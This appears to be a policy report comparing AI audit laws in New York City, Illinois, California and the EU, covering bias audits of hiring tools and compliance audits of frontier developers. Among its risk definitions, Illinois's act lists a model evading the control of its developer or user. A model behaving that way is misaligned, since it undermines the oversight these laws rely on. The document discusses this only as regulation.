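Other weaknesses come from the metric and would remain even if every employer complied. Missing answers can hide a gap, and the median score may be unrelated to the cut-off an employer uses. One auditor objected to comparing every group with the best-performing one. In traditional analyses, the auditor chooses the groups to compare before looking at the data. If an auditor compares a dozen groups and uses the highest rate as the benchmark, that rate is likely to be high partly by luck, which makes the other groups look worse. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report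 how much the missing data could change each result and measure gaps at the cut-offs employers use.

These problems with the metric are mostly specific to bias audits. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen doesn't have to deal with missing demographic data from job applicants. But New York's problems with scope, independence and access to data are relevant to dangerous-capability testing too. A regulator would, however, find frontier developers more easily than employers that don't disclose their hiring software, because frontier developers are few and well known.

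### The "first pancake" defence

One auditor whom Groves and colleagues interviewed compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better. On this view, the law deserves credit for producing public data and an audit market where there had been almost nothing.

The claim about public data is partly right. Without the law, there would probably be no collection of 116 audits to criticise, and nobody outside the companies would know that an auditor had tested a hiring tool with random numbers. The Comptroller's staff used researchers' lists of published audits to check DCWP's work. But academics and the ACLU assembled this record, not the city, and they had to save copies because some employers and auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. The record is also too patchy to show whether discrimination in hiring has fallen, as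 the law intended.

A market for the audits did develop. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors, though three firms produced more than half of the reports. Two practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than the audits. Another said the audits had pushed clients to document their systems and had encouraged staff to take part in decisions about AI. *Null Compliance* similarly argues that the law is most likely to do good by making employers consider whether they need the software at all. These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited to a few interviews and the one company that kept its tools out of New York.

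The defence of New York City's law as a flawed first attempt also depends on later legislators learning from it. Employment law shows some sign of this. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026. They make it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions, whereas New York City's audit law only requires employers to publish the audit results. Illinois legislators have since passed a separate bill that requires audits of frontier developers, and they had New York's mistakes to learn from when they wrote it.

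## Illinois's audit law for frontier developers

Illinois became the first US state to require regular outside audits of frontier developers on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Much of the act follows laws that California and New York passed in 2025, but neither of those laws has an equivalent audit requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires a single audit when a developer first qualifies. That is probably a mistake, since no section heading in the rewritten statute, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, mentions audits.

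The bill passed quickly. LegiScan's record of its progress, *IL SB0315* (2026), shows that the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, filed an amendment on 11 May that replaced the bill's entire text. The Senate approved the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House approved it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Schweikert (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout, while TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit.

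### Who is covered, and what they must publish

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers need an audit. These are developers whose gross revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up funded by investment rather than revenue could therefore train a model as powerful as any on the market without needing an audit.

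The law addresses "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Discrimination isn't on the list, however many people it affects. A claim that an employer's AI discriminates would fall under the Illinois Human Rights Act instead.

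The Act also stops Illinois cities from regulating frontier models. Chicago could probably still pass a version of New York City's hiring law, because it would regulate how employers use a tool, but a vendor whose tool runs on a frontier model might dispute that.

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides whether a capability is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. Other subjects include its use of outside evaluators, the security of its models' weights, its response to incidents and its internal governance. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and its reasons.

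With each new or substantially modified model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It must also send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency) a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

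### What the auditor does

Each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers the framework, the published summaries and the reports on internal use. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Because the duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, the first audit reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

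The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The phrase is familiar from financial auditing, where professional bodies have spent decades writing the standards. Frontier AI has no standards as settled as those, and the Act doesn't assign anyone to write them. TechNet's representative told legislators that without national standards or certifications, auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations", as Schweikert reported. The complaint is reasonable, but it would be stronger if auditors had to decide whether a model was safe, rather than whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, which is mostly a question of fact.

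The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. These would presumably include test results, incident logs and records of meetings where managers approved a release. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the model, and it provides no way to settle disputes about what is necessary. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept restrictions on taking notes or copies. These precautions make sense for a document about how a model could help someone make a pathogen, but if a developer applied them to everything, the auditor would have little evidence to produce if somebody later questioned the findings.

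The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend how the developer could improve. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior staff with real power in charge of them. The report must include the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the audit firm manages them, the audit methods, and the nature of the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results.

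The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website, and must send the redacted copy to the Agency and the state Attorney General. It may remove whatever it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

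Only the developer is certain to have the full report, which it must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The Act entitles state officials only to a version that the developer may redact on the same grounds as the public one, although National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) tells businesses that full reports go to the state.

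The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May had a better rule, which would have let officials see everything except what federal law required the developer to withhold. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, applied the developer's own redactions to the officials' copy. It also narrowed the auditor's duty from reporting any instance of non-compliance to reporting material deviations, but it added the rules on competence, conflicts of interest and methods. Schweikert reports that later amendments responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Agency and the advocacy group Secure AI, but doesn't identify who wanted the redactions.

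The change matters because officials can't judge whether a redaction was justified without seeing what the developer removed. The Attorney General might obtain the full report in a lawsuit. The Act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might sometimes have them.

The Attorney General can sue a large developer that doesn't have the audit done, fails to publish a required document, doesn't follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is trivial. The Act includes no penalty for a careless auditor, and the developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's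 recommendations.

### How a company can pass

The audit checks a company's compliance with the Act, which mostly requires the company to do what it promised in its framework. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's briefing, overstates the requirement by describing it as safety audits of frontier models.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its staff will ask each new model 200 questions about making pathogens, and that it won't release a model that answers more than 100 correctly. A new model answers 90 correctly, and a manager approves its release. The auditor reads the test record, confirms the score and the approval, and reports substantial compliance. The auditor doesn't have to rerun the test or consider whether 100 is a sensible limit. If the model had answered 120 correctly, releasing it would have broken the framework.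 But if the company had raised the limit to 130 before the release and published the change with its reasons, the release would probably have complied.

This gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, because precise promises give the auditor more to check and the Attorney General more to sue over. Illinois legislators could have set limits themselves, or they could have asked auditors to judge whether a framework is adequate, as *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require licensed evaluators to do. Either approach would be difficult while experts disagree about what an adequate framework contains.

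Auditors might have to do more than check records, because the section they audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If a developer has announced that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the auditor arguably has to examine the evidence for that claim, and might ask to test the model if the evidence seemed weak. But the Act doesn't require a test, and a cautious auditor will probably rely on the developer's documents.

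### New York City's faults in the Illinois text

In New York City, each employer decides whether the law applies, based on how much weight managers say they give to a score. Illinois largely avoids this problem, because a company can't change its revenue or its use of computing power by describing its practices differently. Developers still apply the thresholds to themselves, but from 1 January 2027 every large developer must file a disclosure statement, and the Agency must publish a list of those that have filed. The Agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement. Outsiders wouldn't know whether a company missing from the list was below a threshold or breaking the law, the same ambiguity that *Null Compliance* found in New York, but they would have far fewer companies to investigate.

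The 19 May draft of the law explained when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a frontier developer, but the final text omits the explanation. A large company that adapts a rival's openly available model might therefore argue that it hasn't trained a frontier model.

Illinois's independence rules are stricter than New York's about financial ties but looser about prior work. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have any financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But Illinois has no equivalent of New York's rule disqualifying anyone who helped to develop or use the tool. A consultancy could write a company's framework one year and audit it the next, unless a court decided that its consulting fees were a financial interest. Illinois also shares New York's flaw of letting the company being audited choose and pay its auditor, so the company can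 hire a more agreeable one the following year. The duty to disclose conflicts of interest should expose the worst cases.

New York requires no qualifications of its auditors. The Illinois Act requires "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. This only partly fixes the problem, because no official has to check an auditor's competence in advance, and Illinois has no register of auditors like the one California has pursued. The developer decides who is competent, at least until the Attorney General objects. Schweikert reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. An accounting firm could probably qualify by contracting with a few specialists, and that may be enough expertise for an audit of records.

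The clearest improvement is that auditors in Illinois, unlike those in New York, have a legal right to access the materials, most of which the developer itself holds. A developer that refused to hand them over would risk a penalty for failing to have the required audit. It is much less certain that auditors have a right to examine the model.

Illinois also makes results easier to find. Anyone can take the Agency's list and look for the summary and report on each company's website. A researcher could also request the redacted copies in the Agency's files, since the Act doesn't exempt them from public-records requests. Learning much from the reports will be harder. A bias audit of the kind New York requires consists mainly of selection rates, which employers can publish without revealing how the software works, but a report on a developer's safety procedures may contain secrets. Unlike New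 York's law, the Act also sets no minimum period for keeping a report online.

Enforcement is harder to predict. New York's DCWP relied mainly on complaints. Illinois officials will receive the audit reports automatically, and the Act protects developers' safety staff who report violations to them. Large developers must also pay the Agency's costs of administering the law, which could prevent the shortage of resources that DCWP cited. However, the Act requires officials to review incident reports but not audit reports. If they file the audits without checking them, Illinois will repeat New York's failure. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing or inadequate audit.

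### Whether a few large companies are easier to police

A defender of the Illinois law could reply that New York's experience is a poor guide. New York City had to find an unknown number of employers that used hiring software, whereas National Law Review estimates that the Illinois law covers only a handful of developers today. Regulators, journalists and rival companies already know who these developers are and would soon notice if one published no audit report.

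That argument is good for missing audits, New York's most visible failure, but much weaker for bad ones. When DCWP reviewed published audits, it knew which companies to examine and could read their reports, yet it missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found. A short list of developers won't help officials who lack the expertise to assess an audit or can't see the parts that matter.

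Having so few developers may also make auditors less independent. If five developers each hired one auditor a year, a firm that lost a client would lose access to a fifth of the market, so it would have a strong reason to describe a failure as an immaterial deviation. An auditor of hiring software would lose a smaller share of its market if one employer left. The market for frontier audits may grow, since National Law Review expects falling computing costs to bring more companies over the threshold, but then regulators would have more companies to watch. These developers' conduct under California's law will show better than New York's hiring audits how far their size and fame keep them honest.

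### Since the signing

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement, so the Agency needs to have a form and a fee ready by that date. The Act also instructs the Agency to set up a channel for incident reports and to designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's. Any federal rules it designates must include independent audits, a condition that the California and New York laws lack, according to Morrison Foerster.

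Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce the Act, and a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general have urged Congress to regulate AI immediately while preserving the states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, press release, September 2026).

The federal government may try to block state laws like this one. AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* reported in June that President Trump had ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". The White House had not indicated by then that it had taken any state to court. In November the Justice Department announced a broader task force that absorbs its earlier AI task force, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The duties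 MeriTalk lists concern criminal and civil enforcement and don't specifically mention challenges to state laws.

The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn* reports that the Justice Department is supporting a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Minnesota's ban on tools that generate nude images of real people. xAI argues that the ban violates the First Amendment. A developer could also challenge Illinois's law on free-speech grounds, arguing that the state compels it to publish a safety framework and an auditor's findings, though a disclosure rule raises different legal questions from a ban. OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to sue over a law they supported, so a challenge is more likely to come from another developer or the federal government.

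## California's single registry for AI auditors

California is setting up state lists of auditors, with the same lists covering every kind of AI system, whereas Illinois lets each frontier developer decide whether its auditor is competent. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that their sponsors had agreed to coordinate. AB 1405 creates a public registry of people who audit AI systems for compliance with California law. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Neither law requires any company to have an audit.

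The broad scope was deliberate. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described an earlier version of the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute.

### What auditors must do

The state's Government Operations Agency must open the registry by 1 January 2029, according to the bill's final text in CalMatters' database of state bills (*AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors will pay an annual fee and display their registration number in their advertising. They must tell the agency which California laws they audit under, which certifications they hold, which standards they apply and their basis for any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency will publish this information, though auditors may redact trade secrets from the description of their methods.

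Registration involves no exam or inspection, and the agency must state prominently that it doesn't endorse the auditors on the list. An employer could use the registry to find auditors who work under employment law, but it would be relying on what those auditors say about themselves.

The independence rules go further than those in New York City or Illinois, though clients can still choose and pay their auditors. An auditor must refuse a client if a financial, business or other relationship would be likely to impair its judgement. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, it can't evaluate a system, process or control that it helped to design or run. It also can't assign anyone to the audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with the client in the 12 months after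 the audit, but the final law bars this only while the audit is under way.

The auditor must give the client a report covering the audit's scope, the results and supporting evidence, and ways to fix any deficiencies. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This requirement would work equally well for both kinds of audit. A bias auditor would have to disclose that they knew the race and sex of only half the applicants, and a dangerous-capability auditor would have to disclose that a frontier developer had refused to show them its test logs. But AB 1405 doesn't give either auditor a right to the missing material. It also doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so unless another law does, the client may be the only one to learn what the auditor couldn't see.

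Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years. A firm that audits a frontier developer for both California and Illinois could find this difficult, because Illinois lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying. An earlier version of AB 1405 restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information. The final law omits this restriction, though the agency can adopt further standards of professional conduct.

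Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors can't punish employees who do. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Like New York City's enforcement, this system depends heavily on complaints. A client has little reason to complain that its auditor was too lenient, so most reports of lax audits would probably have to come from the auditor's own staff.

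Licensed accountants must register too. If they follow their own profession's rules, AB 1405 treats them as meeting its requirements on independence, competence and the contents of reports, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates any violations. Accountants are well placed to check whether a company followed its procedures, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that they can measure discrimination or test a model for dangerous capabilities.

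### Which audits the registry covers

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure it follows the rules, such as requiring a second manager to approve a release. An earlier version of SB 813 instead defined the audit as a check on whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security.

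A compliance audit of a frontier developer fits this definition best. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor who checks whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its framework is assessing processes the developer needs to comply with state law. An audit that checked compliance only with Illinois law presumably wouldn't count, but if the developer wanted the same audit to cover SB 53, the auditor would have to register in California.

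A bias audit fits less well. Suppose an auditor calculates that a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.73 for women. California forbids discrimination in hiring, so the figure could help show whether the employer broke the law, but the auditor has measured an outcome without assessing a control. If the auditor also examined how the employer monitors the tool and responds to any gaps it finds, the work would look much more like a covered audit. A statistician who only calculated ratios might therefore not have to register or follow the registry's independence rules, while a consultant who only read the employer's monitoring policy would. A court could read "systems" broadly enough to include the calculation, or the agency could settle the question by regulation before 2029.

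The definition fits dangerous-capability tests worst. These tests examine the model, which may be able to help design a pathogen even if the developer's procedures are in order. A laboratory that runs them could probably continue its work without registering.

If the developer's framework promises outside tests, the laboratory's work becomes one of the developer's controls. AB 1405 would then stop the laboratory from auditing that control, because the laboratory would be evaluating its own work. The rule is sensible, but few organisations can test frontier models, so a developer might struggle to find one to run the tests and another that understands the tests well enough to audit them.

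### From a standards commission to a list of experts

SB 813 was more ambitious when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it in July 2026. A seven-member commission would have developed two tiers of standards for AI systems and the ways people use them. The lower tier, minimum compliance standards, would have addressed whether a system met state legal requirements. The upper tier, advanced safety standards, was for systems that substantially exceeded those requirements, and IVOs would have specialised in applying it. The commission would have belonged to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, while the Government Operations Agency ran the registry.

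Legislators removed the commission and both tiers on 24 August, according to a letter from the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group. SB 813 as signed gives the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, so one agency will handle both lists. By 1 January 2028 it must publish application requirements and criteria for IVOs, and develop procedures for suspending or ending their designation. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and can identify suitable ways to measure risk. It must also convene working groups of AI safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies and others to help identify standards. But the law no longer requires anyone to write standards for the audits themselves.

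The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could have all the necessary expertise. Removing the commission made that objection moot. The agency must still cover the same range of subjects, though it can divide them among several working groups.

Designating IVOs is close to accreditation because the agency will judge an applicant's competence before approving it. Registration under AB 1405 involves no such judgement. From 2029, anyone who sells covered audits will have to register, but designation will remain optional and no company will have to hire an IVO. Auditors will have reason to seek designation only if clients, courts or later laws give it some value.

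The law covers the risks of any AI system or model, so a specialist in hiring bias could apply to become an IVO, although The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes IVOs as organisations that can test frontier models. The law doesn't require a designation to name the subjects an IVO is competent in, so an organisation that has proved it can test models for hacking ability might advertise itself to employers as a state-designated expert. The agency could prevent this by limiting each designation to the methods in the application.

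Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues wrote guidelines that show why such limits are needed. They warn that evaluating AI models properly takes experts in subjects ranging from cybersecurity and bias to mental health, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

SB 813 is also unclear about whether laboratories that only test capabilities can register. It defines an IVO as an AI auditor, and AI auditors conduct covered audits, which assess controls. But under another clause, an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. Legislators apparently meant to admit these laboratories but kept a definition that seems to exclude them.

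One clause requires the agency to avoid duplicate work, where practicable, by accepting audits and assessments prepared to meet "substantially similar requirements". The clause applies only to the section on designating IVOs, so it wouldn't let a company use a single audit for several laws. An organisation might be able to submit an existing assessment of its competence, but a developer couldn't use its SB 53 audit to satisfy an employment law unless that law allowed it. Even a broader clause wouldn't help much, because a test for hacking ability and a comparison of selection rates are not substantially similar.

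### What an audit is worth in court

Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given companies a liability shield if private bodies approved by the Attorney General certified their AI models or applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the company could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the injured person proves the basic facts. A later version replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut.

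Suppose certified software steers a delivery robot into a pedestrian. Under the first version, the developer could have defeated the pedestrian's claim by showing that it held a certificate at the time. Under the second, the pedestrian might still have won by proving that the developer had ignored reports of the fault. The legal protection would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification, but also a reason to look for a lenient certifier.

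Legislators later dropped the shield. The final law treats an audit that follows an identified standard as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. The robot's developer could offer the audit as evidence, and the pedestrian could argue that the auditor had missed the fault. The final wording gives companies less protection but applies to more kinds of case. The earlier shield covered only personal injury and property damage, so it probably wouldn't have helped an employer in a discrimination suit. Under the final law, the employer could cite a bias audit that followed an identified standard.

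Nobody yet knows which standards will qualify. The Business Software Alliance objected that the bill doesn't specify who identifies a standard or how. It also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits in case a court held the absence of one against them. Under the law, failing to follow a standard doesn't create liability by itself, but the law lacks the fuller protection the Alliance wanted, which would also have covered a decision not to have an audit. People who want more audits may welcome the pressure on companies to buy them, since SB 813 offers few other reasons to do so.

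### Why California regulated auditors first

By July 2026 California legislators had repeatedly tried to require independent AI audits covering bias, frontier models and chatbots, but the Assembly committee found that no such requirement had become law.

| Bill | Subject | The audit requirement as of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier models | Legislators removed it before the bill became law |
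| AB 1018 | Automated decisions about people | Still in the bill, which awaited a Senate vote |
| SB 503 | Biased AI in health care | Legislators removed it; the bill awaited an Assembly vote |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Legislators removed it before the bill became law |
| AB 1064 | Companion chatbots for children | An earlier version included it; Newsom vetoed the bill |
| AB 2023 and SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Still in both bills, which were moving through the legislature |

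The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in an analysis of SB 53 that legislators dropped the bill's audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. The committee later suggested a broader reason for the failures, based on a letter against AB 1405 from the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and how. AB 1405 and SB 813 supply part of that framework.

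The Business Software Alliance made nearly the opposite argument. It called SB 813 premature because legislators hadn't yet decided which uses of AI needed outside audits or what those audits should examine. If legislators had accepted both arguments, they could never have started, because each step would have had to wait for the other. The Alliance's point still has some merit, because an auditor's competence is hard to judge until someone has decided what the auditor will examine. The vague definition of a covered audit may result from leaving that decision until later.

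The September laws added no audit requirement, and in November Newsom was still urging legislators to make independent testing of frontier models mandatory. If AB 2023 or SB 1119 became law, companion chatbots would need annual audits under professional standards that the Attorney General would write. TechNet warned that California could have two inconsistent audit systems for the same technology. Chatbot auditors might have to follow the Attorney General's standards and also register under AB 1405.

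### Who supported and opposed the bills

Besides Eticas and the Alliance for Secure AI, SB 813's supporters included Children Now, Oakland Privacy and the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body. Most of them backed the July version of the bill, which included a commission and standards. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, praised the two tiers that legislators later removed.

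Most organised opposition came from business. TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The Business Software Alliance said SB 813 set too few minimum qualifications for IVOs, since it doesn't require minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of their methods. This is a good criticism of the text, although the agency could include all three in its criteria. The Alliance's members include OpenAI, a frontier developer, and Workday, which makes hiring software, so it represents companies that would face both kinds of audit.

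The Senate approved the final version of SB 813 37 to 0. After the signing, OpenAI called the two laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer a federal requirement, CIO Dive reported. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told the same publication that she expected more required audits to follow.

### The November recommendations

Later in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and convened four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to recommend further ones. They advised the Government Operations Agency on a report that Newsom released on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training,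 development and deployment.

The proposals would fill several gaps in the September laws. The state would license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It would also consider assigning auditors itself, which would address the concern that auditors go easy on companies that pay them. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would have sufficient access to models and would give regulators unredacted findings, neither of which AB 1405 guarantees.

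It's less clear whether the new duties would reach hiring software. The governor's press release says the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", but UA.News describes them as rules for major developers of advanced models. The main proposals concern emergency shutdowns, incident reports and AI that designs its own successors, and the press release doesn't mention discrimination. If legislators require licensed auditors only for frontier developers, California will have two quite different audit systems despite its single registry.

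None of this is law yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### New York's narrower bill

A New York bill would accredit only auditors of frontier developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May, would require large developers to hire a "third party verifier" every year. Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it would have to choose a state-accredited one.

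To be accredited, a verifier would need staff with expertise in both corporate compliance and the safety of frontier models. The state office in charge would have until July 2028 to write the rules and would have to review them every year. It would have to specify how much access developers must give verifiers, and it could bar a verifier's employees from joining a frontier developer for a period after they leave.

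The verifier would check whether the developer followed its own safety framework and point out where the framework was too vague to check. That would discourage vague promises, a weakness of the Illinois law. The verifier would also assess whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk were consistent with the findings. The verifier itself would publish the summary, and state officials could inspect the full report on request, which Illinois doesn't guarantee.

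This is a stronger system for frontier audits than California's September laws, partly because it was written with specific companies and risks in mind. But it would do nothing for bias audits. New York City's hiring auditors would still need no qualifications, and the state would have no list of them. California's registry could at least hold both kinds of auditor to the same conflict-of-interest rules, if the agency interprets "covered audit" broadly enough to include measuring bias.

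## The EU AI Act: auditing the model or the application

A hiring tool may run on another company's general-purpose model, so an auditor could examine the tool, the model or both. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, has separate rules for the two. Before selling a tool for a sensitive use such as hiring, a company must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. The developer of a general-purpose model that could do harm on a large scale must evaluate the model itself, whatever people later use it for.

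### Who assesses a high-risk application

The Act lists "high-risk" uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Software that filters job applications or ranks candidates falls under employment. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device.

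The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must show that the system meets requirements for data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, among others. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 43*, the provider makes this assessment itself for every use on the list except biometrics, where it may need an outside assessor. The vendor of a résumé ranker therefore assesses its own product, which is usually called a first-party audit.

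The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the procedure's three steps in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements, and verifies that its development and post-sale monitoring of the tool match the documentation. The vendor of a résumé ranker would check its data for bias and decide for itself whether the result was acceptable, since the Act sets no minimum impact ratio. It would have to repeat the assessment if it later modified the tool substantially.

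According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment at first because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with the risks these other systems pose. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring tools without a new law, but it must consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough outside assessors.

New York City requires an outside auditor for hiring tools, but the audit need cover little more than a set of ratios. The EU requires much more, but it lets vendors assess their own compliance. National bodies that enforce non-discrimination rights can obtain a vendor's documentation through the authority that supervises the vendor. This gives vendors some reason to be careful, though the officials would be reading documents that the vendors wrote.

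Companies have a harder time exempting themselves from the EU's rules than from New York City's. A provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, but it must register the system and show its reasoning to authorities on request. The Act denies this exemption to systems that profile people, so a résumé ranker would rarely qualify.

### Notified bodies

The Act calls its outside assessors notified bodies because a national authority approves them and then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. The provider of a biometric system may choose between a notified body and self-assessment if it has fully followed harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way of meeting the law. If it hasn't, or if neither standards nor an official substitute exist, it must use a notified body. Even then, it can choose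 which one, unless the system is for police, immigration or asylum officials, in which case a public authority assesses it.

The maker of a regulated product follows the procedure in the law for that product. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which clarifies that adding AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the maker to hire a notified body.

The amendments also created a list of codes for what each notified body may assess. Some codes cover types of product or biometric system, such as emotion recognition, and others cover the underlying technology, such as generative AI. A body must state the relevant codes when it applies for approval. California's law on independent verification organizations doesn't require anything so specific. The EU's codes suggest that one approval system can cover assessors with very different skills, as long as approval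 for one subject doesn't imply approval for the rest.

However, the European Union's list has no code for hiring tools because the Act doesn't require outside assessment of them. All the codes refer to AI systems, not to general-purpose models on their own. A notified body therefore can't yet get approval to audit hiring tools for bias or to test models for dangerous capabilities.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

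The Act's requirements were due to apply to hiring tools on 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

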